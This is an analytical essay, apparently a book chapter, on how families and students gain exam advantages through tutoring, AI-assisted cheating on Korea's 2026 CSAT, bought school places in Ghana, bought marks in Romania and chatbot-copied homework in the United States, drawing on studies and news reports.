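The Korean studies suggest that pupils learn something from tutoring, but less than one would expect from its price. How much they learn must depend on the lesson. A tutor who finds out why a girl keeps getting fractions wrong and explains them again is teaching her mathematics. A class that practises one type of CSAT question until everyone can do it in 90 seconds may also teach some mathematics, but much of the benefit is speed on that type of question. Few families have reason to care about the difference, since both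 lessons raise the score.

### Killer questions

In June 2023, five months before that year's exam, President Yoon Suk Yeol objected to "killer questions", the extremely hard ones meant to separate the best candidates. He argued that they went beyond what schools taught and so drove families to private academies. The head of the institute that sets the CSAT resigned, and the education ministry promised to leave such questions out.

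Tutoring could remain valuable after the killer questions were removed. Universities still wanted to tell the top candidates apart, and grades still depended on rank, so examiners had to separate candidates with other questions. Academies could prepare pupils for those too. The November 2023 exam was so hard that only one candidate got full marks.

Families' total spending on tutoring rose from 26 trillion won in 2022 to 27.1 trillion in 2023 and 29.2 trillion in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily. These figures cannot isolate the effect of the new policy. Prices were rising, and in early 2024 the government announced a large increase in medical school places, which gave more pupils a reason to aim for medicine. The sudden policy change may itself have led worried parents to ask the academies what would replace the killer questions.

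Removing the killer questions could still have improved what pupils learn. It is a poor use of an ordinary pupil's time to spend hours on problems that no school teaches and most candidates will get wrong. But some of the mathematics ones required insight, and a candidate racing through many moderately hard questions has less time to think about each one.

### Teachers who sold questions

Academies compete partly on their practice questions, and schoolteachers know how to write good ones. In February 2025 South Korea's state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, reported that 249 teachers had sold questions to academies and private tutors between 2018 and mid-2023. The teachers earned about 21.3 billion won (roughly $15 million), an average of 85 million won each.

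Most of the questions that academies bought were practice questions, not leaked exam papers. A pupil learns the same algebra from a good question whether her own teacher wrote it for free or an academy paid for it. The sale mainly affects which pupils see the question, and seeing it helps them in a contest for rank because other pupils haven't seen it.

The auditors found that some teachers had put questions they sold to academies into their own schools' exams, so the academies' pupils had already seen them. School marks also count towards university admission. As with the applicants who learned Koretz's 40 words, these pupils' marks were poor evidence of what else they knew. Academies also sought out teachers who had worked on the CSAT or the EBS textbooks linked to it. In the November 2022 CSAT, an English passage closely matched one in a well-known tutor's practice materials, and the education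 ministry later asked the police to investigate.

The teachers made money from their sales whatever their customers learned. The academies that bought from them gained a reputation for predicting the exam, and parents paid for that reputation because they could not easily judge how well an academy taught.

### Limits on tutoring in Korea and China

In the two-family example, a ban on tutoring would leave each family with 10 million won instead of 5 million. But if only one family broke the ban, it would get 13 million. A limit therefore helps only if nearly everyone obeys it, and lessons in private homes are hard to police.

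South Korea's military government banned almost all private tutoring in 1980, and the Constitutional Court struck down the ban in 2000. Regional authorities now set closing times for private academies instead. Academies in Seoul must stop teaching at 10 p.m., while some other regions allow later classes for high school pupils.

Hoon Choi and Álvaro Choi (2016) found that pupils did not significantly reduce the time or money they spent on tutoring overall when authorities made academies close earlier. Some replaced academy classes with other kinds of tutoring, and high school pupils with good marks and rich families bought more of the most expensive kind. The rule limited one way of buying an advantage without making the advantage less valuable. It may have spared some pupils late nights in class, but it also favoured families who could pay for a tutor at home.

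China went much further in July 2021. Its "double reduction" policy, which also aimed to reduce homework, banned companies from making a profit from teaching school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory schooling, and from teaching them these subjects at weekends or in school holidays. By February 2022 the education ministry counted fewer than 10,000 centres teaching school subjects, down from about 124,000, a drop of 92%.

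A survey by Beijing Normal University in early 2022 found that more than four-fifths of pupils had no outside tutoring in school subjects. The government's ban may have had a smaller effect than this suggests, because families had an obvious reason not to admit to lessons it was trying to stamp out. Two years after the ban, parents told Reuters that tutoring had continued in secret, often one-to-one and at higher prices, and that the policy had mainly helped the rich. A few interviews cannot show how common this was, but the parents described the same shift that Choi and Choi measured in Korea.

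China closed the tutoring companies but kept the competitive entrance exams for senior high school and university, so families had as much reason as before to want an advantage. Where parents stopped paying for tutoring, the ban may have left children with more free time and families with less debt. The number of closed centres does not show whether those children learned less.

### Confirmed AI cheating in autumn 2026

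A candidate who gets answers from a device during an exam learns nothing from doing so. South Korea had several such cases before the 2026 CSAT. Liu (2026), in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero*, describes two incidents in May at Korean tests of English, whose results many employers use in hiring. Supervisors also caught applicants wearing smart glasses at entrance exams at the University of Seoul on 3 October and at Yonsei University a week later. Jung (2026) reports in *AI glasses raise cheating fears ahead of CSAT, putting teachers under pressure* that the University of Seoul barred its applicant for three years.

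The cheating case that alarmed the whole country was in a professional exam, the national tax accountancy qualification. In April 2026 a candidate answered 159 of 160 first-stage questions correctly and was later named top scorer overall. Other candidates doubted the score, and on 13 November the government promised to request an investigation. Two days later the 34-year-old admitted using a miniature camera, a smartphone and generative AI. He had also cheated in the first stage of the public accountancy exam, according to Jung (2026), in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI*.

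Police sought to arrest him for obstructing official duties. On 3 December a Seoul court refused the warrant because it saw no risk that he would flee or destroy evidence, according to The Korea Times' *Court rejects arrest warrant for top scorer in tax accountant exam cheating* (2026). The ruling did not settle the criminal case.

His near-perfect score was a warning sign like the ones Jacob and Levitt looked for in Chicago, and in this case the suspicion was right. But such signs also cast suspicion on honest people. The youngest candidate to pass the same exam faced accusations online after a high score in one subject, and replied with pictures of textbooks full of underlining and handwritten notes.

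Other Asian countries have had similar cases. In 2024 Tokyo police referred an applicant to prosecutors for using smart glasses in an entrance exam at Waseda University. During China's university entrance exam in June 2025, several companies, including Tencent and Moonshot, switched off their chatbots' ability to read photographs. This measure depends on the companies' cooperation and inconveniences everyone with an honest use for the feature.

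### The exam of 19 November

The tax candidate confessed four days before the CSAT. On 17 November Prime Minister Han Seong-sook announced that the government would ban smart devices from test rooms, block Wi-Fi at exam sites and send 8,400 extra staff to help about 75,000 supervisors. Cheats would face a ten-year ban from the exam, criminal charges and the loss of any university place they had won. In October the planned ban for having smart glasses had been one year. Having a banned device would count as cheating even if the candidate didn't use it (The Korea Times, *PM announces package of measures to prevent cheating on college entrance exam*, 2026).

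The rules kept changing until the day before the exam, when the authorities told candidates not to bring their own marking pens or erasers. Education Minister Choi Kyo-jin made matters worse at a parliamentary hearing when he was asked whether he could prevent AI-assisted cheating and answered, "Perhaps because of my age, I don't think I could." He resigned on 22 November and apologised for the last-minute changes (Jung, 2026, *Education minister resigns amid backlash over CSAT anti-cheating measures*). The president accepted his resignation within an hour.

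On exam day the authorities sent emergency alerts to mobile phones across the country to expose any that candidates had kept. The next day the ministry counted 111 cases involving electronic devices. The alerts exposed 54, other checks exposed 52, and supervisors caught the other five candidates using a device, according to The Korea Times' *Over 110 caught with illegal electronic devices during CSAT* (2026).

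By 25 November the ministry had counted 474 violations of all kinds, up from 279 the year before. *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건 적발...지난해보다 3.6배 늘어* (박, 2026) gives the 2026 figures and the change in each, which were used to calculate the 2025 figures below.

| Violation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart devices | 31 | 112 |
| Other electronic devices | 53 | 51 |
| Writing answers after time was up | 102 | 127 |
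| Breaking the answer-sheet rules in the fourth session | 74 | 127 |
| Other, such as ignoring a supervisor | 19 | 57 |
| Total | 279 | 474 |

Smart devices account for 81 of the 195 additional cases. The rest came from offences unrelated to AI, such as writing after time was up. Thousands of extra staff were watching and the alerts were new, so staff would have caught more people even if candidates had behaved as they did in 2025. The figures therefore do not show whether cheating increased.

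More than 550,000 people had registered for the exam, so the smart-device cases amount to about one candidate in 5,000. Many of those candidates may have forgotten to hand in a phone. The Straits Times' *South Korea's education minister quits over exam cheating chaos* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether all the phones were meant for cheating. Xinhua's *Cheating cases in S. Korea's college entrance exam surge nearly 70 pct* (2026) reports that the ministry filed criminal complaints against six candidates in cases involving smartphones, a miniature camera and smart glasses. These are the most serious known cases. Using or carrying a device does not prove that an AI system answered any CSAT questions, and police were still investigating.

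### Suspicion without evidence

Fear of cheating was much more widespread than the known cases. In *Students take Korea's biggest college exam amid AI cheating fears*, Park (2026) met pupils outside an exam site who worried that supervisors would mistake their ordinary horn-rimmed glasses for smart ones. One had heard of others switching to metal frames.

Schools and academies normally celebrate anyone with a perfect CSAT score. This year, at least three candidates who believed they had one after marking their own answers avoided publicity for fear of being accused of cheating, according to *CSAT perfect scorers shun spotlight amid AI cheating suspicions* (Jung, 2026). An honest top score is worth less when people cannot tell which top scores are genuine.

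Investigators planned to look for AI cheating by comparing wireless signals recorded at exam sites with the records of AI services, and to extend the search to the 2025 exam, according to *수능 끝나도 AI 부정행위 추적 계속…지난해 수능까지 조사 확대* (손, 2026). Exam papers can also help, because a candidate who solved a mathematics problem usually leaves some working. Officials did not plan to check all of the previous year's papers because they considered this physically impossible with about half a million candidates, according to *과거 수능 부정행위도 '추적 조사'⋯시험지 남아있다면 가능* (김, 2026). They would look at individual papers after a credible tip. As of early December, the 2026 scores had not been released and were due on the 11th.

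### Changing the exam

The day after the exam, President Lee Jae Myung called for an overhaul of national testing. Some proposals target only cheating. The education ministry wants metal detectors at the entrances and radio detectors in the exam halls, at an estimated cost of about 40 billion won. The government is also considering exam papers that AI systems cannot read properly, according to *내년 수능 때는 재난 문자 안 간다...대신 정부가 선택한 '이것'* (김, 2026). If these measures work, they will protect the value of an honest score, but they will not affect the competition between the Kims and the Parks, because neither family cheated.

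Other proposals would change what the CSAT measures. In August, before the scandal, the National Education Commission suggested considering written answers, and fixed grade boundaries in place of ranking. Written answers might encourage kinds of teaching that do not raise multiple-choice scores. They would not stop AI cheating, since chatbots can also write essays, and the October incident at the University of Seoul happened in an essay exam.

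Marking is another difficulty. Song Ki-chang, the chancellor of Sungsan Hyo University, thinks the CSAT would produce too many written answers for people to mark by hand. More than 130 Seoul schools are testing an AI system that suggests scores for written answers, up from 66 in 2025, according to *AI could shorten CSAT's lifespan* (Jung, 2026). Song expects AI marking to favour conventional answers and pupils to start writing whatever the system rewards (Jung, 2026, *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny*). His prediction applies Goodhart's law, and academies would be well placed to teach the preferred style.

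Song would rather give more weight to universities' own entrance exams, and some educators would reduce the CSAT to a basic qualification. Pupils who were sure of passing would have no reason to compete for the last few CSAT marks, just as Georgia's strongest students had little reason to chase grades above the scholarship threshold. But the leading universities would still have more applicants than places, so families would probably pay for help with each university's exam instead. Preparing for several exams could cost more than preparing for one.

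Changing how the exam is graded may do little to reduce spending on tutoring. The CSAT has used fixed grade boundaries for English since 2017, so one candidate's top grade no longer prevents another from getting one. English is still one of the subjects on which families spend the most.

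## Bought school places in Ghana and bought exam marks in Romania

South Korean families pay for tutoring, but their children still have to earn the score. In Ghana and Romania, some families have paid for the school place or the exam mark itself. Undercover reporters in Ghana bought pupils places at senior high schools without changing the pupils' exam results. In Romania, families bought marks on the school-leaving exam. Researchers know much more about the Romanian trade because bought marks, unlike bought places, show up in exam statistics.

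### How Ghana's computer assigns places

Ghanaian children spend six years in primary school and three in junior high school, then take the Basic Education Certificate Examination (BECE). Before 2005, the heads of senior high schools met at regional conferences and chose pupils by their grades. Many applicants had the same grades, so heads had wide discretion, and some took bribes. The government then replaced this process with the Computerised School Selection and Placement System.

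Ajayi (2022), in *School Choice and Educational Mobility*, explains the method, which economists call deferred acceptance. Each pupil lists programmes at particular schools in order of preference, and the computer works through the lists in rounds:

1. It considers every pupil for her first choice. It provisionally gives each programme's places to the applicants with the best exam results and rejects the rest.
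2. It considers each rejected pupil for her next choice, alongside the pupils who provisionally hold places there. The best results win again, so a pupil can lose a place she held in the previous round.
3. It repeats the second step until no rejected pupil has a choice left to try. The provisional places then become final.

Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one place each. Ama has the best result, Kofi the next best and Esi the weakest. Ama and Kofi both list X, Y and Z in that order, while Esi lists Y and then Z. In the first round Ama gets X and Esi gets Y. Kofi is rejected at X and then takes Y from Esi, who moves to Z. Kofi lost nothing by putting X first, so pupils have no reason to misstate their order of preference. But they still have to think about which schools to list, because the list is short.

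In 2026 each pupil's list in Ghana had eight choices, with at most two from the most sought-after group of schools, according to Graphic Online's *CSSPS guide* (2026). Pupils used to submit their lists before the exam, but the education minister announced that they would now choose after seeing their results (quoted in Ghanaian Times' *Govt reviews CSSPS to address placement challenges*, 2026). The computer ranks candidates by their aggregate, which is the sum of their grades in six subjects. The best possible aggregate is 6. Raw marks break ties between candidates who want the same school, programme and type of place, boarding or day. Candidates who get none of their choices can pick from the remaining vacancies.

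### Too many applicants for a few schools

Ghana's government sorts senior high schools into categories, originally by their facilities. Category A had 65 schools when the scheme began in 2009. Ajayi compares the prestige of the 34 schools founded before independence in 1957 to that of Ivy League universities in the United States.

The table uses figures the deputy education minister gave in September 2026, as reported in *Over 500,000 BECE candidates secure placement in 2026 CSSPS exercise* (Adams, 2026).

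| School category | Vacancies | Candidates' first choices | First choices per vacancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76,417 | 313,283 | 4.1 |
| B | 250,366 | 176,614 | 0.7 |
| C | 468,652 | 123,577 | 0.3 |

Ghana had almost 800,000 places for about 605,000 qualified candidates, so only the top schools were short of places. About 28,000 candidates applied to Achimota School, which had roughly 1,300 places. Of those applicants, 14,800 had strong aggregates, between 6 and 12, according to Graphic Online's *Aburi Girls, Achimota schools over subscribed for 2026 placement for SHS students* (2026). Even if the school had considered only these applicants, it would have turned away more than nine in ten of them.

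Families cannot openly outbid one another for these places, so anyone who can secretly control one has something valuable to sell. In 2007 public senior high schools charged boarders up to $570 a year, about half of Ghana's income per person, but the state has since made these schools free.

### What undercover reporters bought

In 2022 the education ministry ran a "resolution centre" at a hall in Accra, where families could complain about school placements. Reporters from The Fourth Estate, an investigative project of the Media Foundation for West Africa, went there undercover and published their findings in 2023. A security guard introduced them to a cleaner. The cleaner dealt with a woman who used to run the ministry's canteen and who got places through other middlemen.

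| School | Price asked (GH₵) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Apam (Category B) | 4,000 | The guards who quoted the price could not arrange it |
| Aggrey Memorial | 8,500 | The pupil got a place |
| Archbishop Porter Girls | 8,500 | The cleaner refused an offer of 5,000 |
| Wesley Girls | 10,000, then 11,000 | The sellers took 11,000 but could not arrange it |
| Mfantsiman Girls (Category A) | 7,000 to 8,500 at first | A pupil got a place for the 11,000 already paid |

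The reporters paid GH₵19,500 (roughly $2,600 at the time) for the two places they obtained. One pupil got a place at Aggrey Memorial less than a day after the cleaner agreed to the change, although she had not listed the school among her choices.

These two placements are the best evidence that the sellers could provide places. Parents' accounts of paying are weaker evidence, because many sellers may be swindlers. Graphic Online's *Security agencies probe 2022 CSSPS bribery allegations* (2022) describes a writer, Maxwell Maundy, who paid GH₵3,000 for a place his daughter never got. Other parents said they had paid between GH₵3,000 and GH₵10,000.

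Police arrested eight people after the reporters handed over their evidence. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring with a public servant, but none of them worked for the ministry, the Ghana Education Service (which runs public schools) or the secretariat in charge of free senior high schools. The arrests therefore did not show who inside the system, if anyone, had changed the placements.

### Where people could override the computer

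Officials had legitimate ways to place pupils by hand. George Atta Boateng, a former coordinator of the system, told The Fourth Estate that schools had once reserved 30% of their places for local children. A "protocol" quota of 10% later replaced this, half for the ministry and half for the schools. The education minister at the time said unscrupulous people were selling places on protocol lists. He said the ministry did not ask where the children came from before approving the names that school heads submitted.

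In September 2026 a ministry spokesman said the heads' quota was about 5% of vacancies. Across all Category A schools, that would be about 3,800 places. Officials also manually place candidates whom the computer could not match. In 2022 the computer placed about 368,000 of the 555,000 candidates who qualified, and officials placed another 99,000. Most of those manual placements may have been proper, but a bought place would be hard to spot among so many.

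Category A had tighter controls. A ministry memo gave full access to only two people, the minister and the head of the Ghana Education Service, Kwasi Opoku-Amankwa. The Fourth Estate concluded that one of them must have approved the place at Mfantsiman Girls. The evidence doesn't prove this, since somebody else could have used either man's login. One suspect told police that two brothers, one of them an IT specialist, had made the change.

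### The inquiry and later allegations

The ministry had appointed a six-member committee to investigate the 2022 placements. By February 2023 it had not published the committee's report, but The Fourth Estate obtained a copy. The committee called the placement process "shrouded in secrecy", according to *School Placement is shrouded in secrecy* (Aziamor-Mensah and Adobea-Owusu, 2023). The committee could not examine the live system. It asked the consultant who ran the system for records of who had made each placement in Category A and B schools, and for the number of vacancies before and after, but he supplied neither. Even the system's coordinator said he could not check whose login had made a disputed change that year.

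The committee found that the system's controls were poor, but it could not establish who had sold places. Opoku-Amankwa told the committee that the records linked one paid placement to the minister's login, which he said another person used. He also said he lost access to the records soon afterward. A ministry spokesman disputed this and listed Category A placements that Opoku-Amankwa had approved. The committee could not check either account.

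In April 2022, Opoku-Amankwa had asked the police and the National Investigations Bureau to investigate. He said the bureau withdrew after a month and the police interviewed him once and went no further. At the time, the ministry described parents' complaints as isolated cases. Opoku-Amankwa lost his post later that year.

The allegations continued after a new government took office in 2025. That September, a social media post supposedly by a woman who had paid for a place at Aburi Girls spread widely. The ministry dismissed the post as false but opened an investigation, and had not identified the person behind it, according to Starr FM. In October Joseph Azumah, a member of parliament, said someone had shown him evidence of paying GH₵30,000 for a place. The ministry asked the national security services to investigate, according to *Education Ministry Launches Investigation into Allegations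 of Bribery in SHS Placement Process* (Moro, 2025). Both claims are still allegations.

In September 2026 police arrested two young women at the resolution centre. They allegedly defrauded people of between GH₵9,500 and GH₵22,000 each by pretending they could arrange school places, according to Graphic Online's *SHS admissions and bribery* (2026). The same month, placement slips circulated online that seemed to show officials had changed pupils' schools. The ministry said the slips were forgeries and its records showed no such changes, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026).

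Graphic Online's *Ministry to digitise shs placement complaints system* reports that the ministry plans to take complaints online from 2027. Families would meet fewer middlemen, but the change would not by itself limit who can override the computer's placements.

### Pupils who cannot pay

A student who tries only to maximise her score may neglect everything the exam leaves out, but she still has to learn what is on it. A family that wants only a school place and buys one needs neither the learning nor the score, so a better exam would make no difference to it.

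The buyer's child may still learn more, since she spends three years at a better-equipped school, but another pupil loses that chance. If somebody buys the only place at school X in the earlier example, Ama moves down to Y, Kofi moves down to Z, and Esi gets none of her choices. Schools can also admit extra pupils, which makes classrooms more crowded for everyone.

The sale of places could also discourage pupils who cannot pay. Suppose one of them would give up 1,000 hours of her time for a place at a top school. Another 200 hours of study would raise her chance of getting one from 20% to 50%. That improvement is worth 300 hours to her, so she studies. Now suppose officials sell a share *s* of the places, and her chances fall in proportion. She will do the extra study only if

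300 × (1 − s) > 200

which means that *s* must be less than a third. If officials sell 5% or 10% of the places, she will carry on studying. If rumours convince her that they sell half, she will give up, even if the rumours are wrong. The ministry therefore has good reason to expose false stories about bribery as well as real bribery.

Not every pupil would respond this way. A pupil who would have barely qualified may study harder, since fewer places are left for pupils who can't pay. The exam also decides who gets into the better Category B schools, and what a pupil learns is useful wherever she goes.

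Nobody appears to have measured how the sale of school places in Ghana affects the effort of pupils who cannot buy one. The number of poor pupils at top schools would be a bad measure of this, because it would probably be low even without bribery. Ajayi used placement data from 2007 to 2009 to compare pupils with the same exam results, and found that those from low-performing public junior high schools applied to less selective schools, partly because they lived farther from the best schools and cared more about being close to home.

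### How Romanians bought marks

Romania's school-leaving exam, the Baccalaureate, is the main or only basis for admission to many university courses. To pass, candidates need at least 5 out of 10 on every paper and an average of at least 6. In the 2000s about 80% or more passed, although Romanian teenagers did worse on the PISA tests than those in any of 15 other European countries. *The Impact of an Unexpected Wage Cut on Corruption* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2014) describes two kinds of bribe that helped to keep the pass rate high.

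The first kind of bribe was collective. Before the exam, a class collected money for the supervisors, who then ignored copying or helped with it. Contributing was voluntary but normal, and most pupils could afford it. The second kind was individual. A richer family paid a larger sum, often through a teacher or principal, to have a marker raise the candidate's score or to have the candidate's paper replaced with a correct one. In the 2010 court cases, such bribes cost about €350 for one written paper and €500 for the whole exam. In one school, police found 56 envelopes containing money and pupils' names.

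### A pay cut just before the exam

On 7 May 2010 the Romanian government unexpectedly announced a 25% pay cut for all public employees, including teachers, from 1 July. Pupils sat the Baccalaureate in June. Prosecutors later charged about 150 people over that year's exam, compared with almost nobody in earlier years. So many candidates handed in identical answers, even in essays, that the media called it the "Xeroxed exam".

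To test whether the pay cut had increased bribery, Borcan and colleagues compared public schools with private ones, whose staff kept their full pay. They used the written exam in Romanian language and literature, which everyone took and had changed little since 2007. In 2010 the average mark in public schools rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to private schools, and the share of pupils passing that exam rose by 3.3 percentage points.

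Extra learning is an unlikely explanation, because teachers and pupils had only a few weeks after the announcement to change how hard they worked. Ordinary copying is also unlikely, because pupils from public and private schools sat in the same rooms under the same supervisors. But public school principals served on exam committees and private ones did not, so public school pupils could more easily pay individual bribes. The relative gain came from the most corrupt counties, and the study found no effect in counties with little corruption.

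The researchers did not observe the bribes, and only about 6% of the schools were private. Still, it is hard to think of a reason other than bribery why marks would rise in public schools, within weeks, and only where corruption was already common. Teachers needed the money more that spring, while pupils' reasons for wanting high marks had not changed.

### Cameras and penalties

After the scandal, the government threatened teachers who took bribes with dismissal or prison and banned pupils caught cheating from retaking the exam for at least a year. Twenty-five of the country's 42 counties also put cameras in exam centres in 2011, and the other 17 followed in 2012. *Fighting Corruption in Education* (2017), by the same researchers, studied the results of more than 730,000 pupils who took the exam between 2009 and 2012.

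The pass rate fell from 81.3% in 2009 to 48.2% in 2011 and stayed there in 2012. Part of this fall came from the exam becoming harder to pass in 2010, rather than from the campaign against cheating. Until then, about three-quarters of candidates had chosen physical education as an optional subject, and more than 90% of them had received full marks. The written Romanian paper kept its format, so it gives a fairer comparison. Its average mark fell from 7.02 in 2010 to 6.15 in 2011, about half a standard deviation.

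Pupils also took an oral exam in Romanian, on the same material, about a week before the written one. From 2010 it did not count towards passing or university admission, so nobody had a reason to pay for a better result. This made it a kind of audit test, although examiners sorted pupils into only three levels. Oral results did not get worse in 2011 or 2012. Pupils apparently knew as much Romanian as before, and the written marks fell because fewer of them were false.

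Marks fell everywhere in 2011, but they fell more in the counties with cameras. Borcan and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of the cameras beyond that of the threat of punishment. The table shows their estimates.

| Effect of cameras | All pupils | Poor pupils | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (percentage points) | −9.5 | −14.3 | −8.1 |
| Overall mark (points out of 10) | −0.51 | −0.78 | −0.43 |

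The counties that waited until 2012 to install cameras were poorer and cited a lack of funds, so the timing was not random. The estimates control for existing differences between counties and for each county's own trend. The effect of the penalties is less certain because they began in every county at once.

Neighbouring Moldova introduced the two measures a year apart. Its pass rate fell from above 90% to 88.3% after the government threatened cheats with punishment in 2012, then to 68.3% when cameras became compulsory in 2013. Moldova's threats were less believable than Romania's, which followed a wave of trials, but the larger drop in 2013 suggests that penalties work much better when people expect to be caught.

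### Why poorer pupils lost more

The gap in marks between poor and richer pupils widened, although Borcan and colleagues had expected the campaign to help poor pupils, since richer families could pay larger bribes. The cameras also reduced poor pupils' chances of getting into an elite university for which the researchers had data.

The difference between the two kinds of bribe may explain this. When a class paid its supervisors to allow copying, almost everyone in the room could benefit, and the cameras made that much riskier. But the cameras could not record a private payment to someone who marked the papers later. If richer families kept making such payments, the campaign removed the cheap way to cheat and left the expensive one. This is only an inference, because the study has no record of who paid for what.

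The gap also widened between poor and better-off pupils who had earned similar grades in middle school. This suggests that it did not widen only because poor pupils tended to have weaker school records and may have depended more on copying. A household survey showed no increase in private tutoring for high school pupils, which is evidence against richer families having switched from bribes to tutoring.

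In the 2015 version of the study, Borcan and colleagues found that pupils' ability predicted their exam results better after the crackdown. The marks therefore became both more accurate and more unequal. Part of the earlier equality between rich and poor candidates had been false, so removing the cameras would be a poor way to help pupils who had learned less. Closer checks on markers might reduce richer families' remaining advantage.

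It is less clear whether honest exams made anyone study more. In the counties that installed cameras first, marks recovered slightly in 2012. The researchers mention greater effort by pupils or parents as one possible reason, but they did not measure how long pupils studied.

### Buying both in the United States

In an American fraud, families could buy either a higher test score or a university place. In March 2019 federal prosecutors charged 50 people in an investigation known as Operation Varsity Blues. William "Rick" Singer, a college admissions consultant, bribed test administrators so that an accomplice could correct applicants' answers on the SAT or ACT. He also bribed university coaches to present applicants as athletic recruits, including some who did not play the sport. Singer pleaded guilty and was sentenced in 2023 to three and a half years in prison.

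The coaches had power similar to that of Ghanaian school heads with protocol places. Selective universities normally admit athletes with weaker academic records if a coach wants them, so a corrupt coach could sell this exception. Singer called this the "side door".

The table compares the two purchases with an honest result.

| | Does the exam mark reflect what the pupil knew? | What would expose it? |
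|---|---|---|
| Earned mark and place | Yes, within the limits of the exam | Nothing to expose |
| Bought mark | No | A new test under strict supervision |
| Bought place | Yes, but it did not decide who got in | Comparing the marks of everyone admitted |

A bought mark can distort the first admission decision and also mislead anyone who relies on it later. It resembles the sold certificate in Spence's signalling model, from which employers learn nothing about the worker. A bought place leaves the marks accurate, so in principle an investigator can find it without retesting anyone. In Ghana, the investigator would look for pupils admitted to a programme with weaker results than candidates it had rejected, then ask who approved each exception and why. The 2022 committee asked for the records needed to do this but did not get them.

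## Online homework in the United States before and after ChatGPT

American students can get false homework marks by copying from a friend, a website or a chatbot, and colleges rarely punish them for it. This is easier than getting a false exam mark was in Romania, where a family needed money and a willing official. Unlike buying a mark, copying homework can also leave students knowing less, because they miss the practice.

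Many American schools and colleges assign homework on websites that grade it automatically. The sites also record how long a student spends on each problem, so researchers can look for signs of copying without relying on what students admit.

### Copying before chatbots

David Palazzo, David Pritchard and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied physics students who did their homework on the website Mastering Physics. They counted a problem as copied if a student submitted the right answers faster than an average student could have read the question and typed them in, according to MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds*. Although this method misses students who copied slowly, it found about 50% more copying than MIT students had admitted to in an anonymous survey.

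*Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying* found that most students copied less than 10% of their problems. Those who copied more than 30% had started the semester with the same ability in mathematics and physics as everyone else, but were over three times as likely to fail. Students who copied homework problems scored about two letter grades lower on similar exam problems that required algebra. Copiers did no worse on conceptual questions, and they learned the topics on which they had done their own homework, so their results are hard to attribute to a general lack of talent or interest.

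The timing of the copying suggests that students copied because they were running out of time. Two nights before the weekly deadline, students who copied little had finished about half of the assignment, while heavy copiers had finished about 15%. In surveys, students who cared most about their grade copied more than those who cared most about their education. Students who only wanted to pass tended to start late and copy as the deadline approached, much like the effort-savers described earlier.

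Arnold Glass, a psychology professor at Rutgers University, and Mengxue Kang, a graduate student there, studied 2,433 students in lecture courses over eleven years. They compared students' answers to online homework questions and later exam questions about the same fact or principle. According to Rutgers, the share of students who did worse on the exam than on the homework rose from 14% in 2008 to 55% in 2017, even though working out an answer at home should make the matching exam question easier.

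In the last two years of the study, Glass and Kang also asked students how they did their homework. Homework benefited students who worked out their own answers but not those who copied them from another source. Students with high homework marks and low exam marks, who were more likely to have looked up their answers, scored half to a full letter grade lower on exams. In a Rutgers interview, *A Quick Google Search May Help Homework but Harms Grades*, Glass blames smartphones because they spread over the same years and he sees no other plausible explanation.

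The rise from 14% to 55% may exaggerate the loss of learning. Looking up answers raises homework marks, so more students will do worse on the exam than on the homework even if they know as much as before. Comparing students who copied with students who didn't is more informative, but weaker students may copy more. This is less of a problem in the MIT study because its heavy copiers started the semester at the same level as their classmates.

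Glass advises students to enter their own answer, even a guess, before looking up the correct one online. He expects them to remember the correct answer if they had to fix their own, but to forget both the question and the answer if they looked it up immediately.

### Websites that sell answers

A student could find the answer to a standard question with a search engine, but she needed someone to solve a new one. For about $15 a month, subscribers to Chegg, an American company, could post up to 20 questions a month for its experts to answer, and could read the answers to other subscribers' questions.

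*Contract cheating by STEM students through a file sharing website* (Lancaster and Cotarlan, 2021) counted the questions students posted on Chegg in five science and engineering subjects. From September 2019 to March 2020, students posted about 13% more questions a day than in the same months a year earlier. From April to August 2020, after the pandemic moved classes and exams online, they posted 196% more than in the same months of 2019. Many of the questions looked like exam questions, and Chegg's experts could answer them before a typical exam ended.

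Some of the increase probably came from honest students who could no longer ask a classmate or visit a teacher's office. But researchers at an Australian university found clear evidence of cheating when they searched Chegg for their own engineering school's assignments and online exams. They found 1,180 matching questions from 23 of the 41 courses they checked. Chegg's experts had answered a quarter of these within 42 minutes and half within 90 minutes.

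Chegg told Times Higher Education that such misuse breaches its terms and that it offers teachers a free tool to block exam questions during an exam. Use of Chegg fell after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 but was still above its 2019 level when the Australian researchers' count ended in mid-2023. A chatbot had advantages over Chegg because it answered in seconds, was free and left no public copy of the question for a teacher to find.

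### Word problems and graph problems

The number of students who began to use chatbots for homework is harder to establish. In surveys, American high school students admitted to about as much cheating after ChatGPT's release as before. But students may not admit to using chatbots, or may not consider it cheating. In an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, Sina Rismanchian of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues found that more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it.

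Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied what students did using ten years of records from ALEKS, a mathematics website owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. More than four million students use the site each year. ALEKS did not add an AI tutor or AI-written hints during this period, so any help from AI had to come from outside the site.

The study compares word problems with graph problems. A word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires her to read a plot and move points or lines on the screen. She could send a chatbot a screenshot, but she would still have to draw the graph herself.

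If students had become faster at mathematics, or if ALEKS had become easier to use, both word problems and graph problems should have taken less time. If students were pasting problems into chatbots, the time should have fallen mainly for word problems. The table gives a difference-in-differences comparison, with graph problems as the unaffected group. It shows how the time spent on word problems changed relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

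| Level of course | Change in time on word problems | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% (no detectable change) | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The college figure comes from a fall of about 2.8% per quarter, which compounds to 26.9% over eleven quarters. The time spent on graph problems stayed about the same. Before ChatGPT, college and high school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems compared with graph problems. Allowing for that trend increases the estimated falls to 36% for college and 37% for high school.

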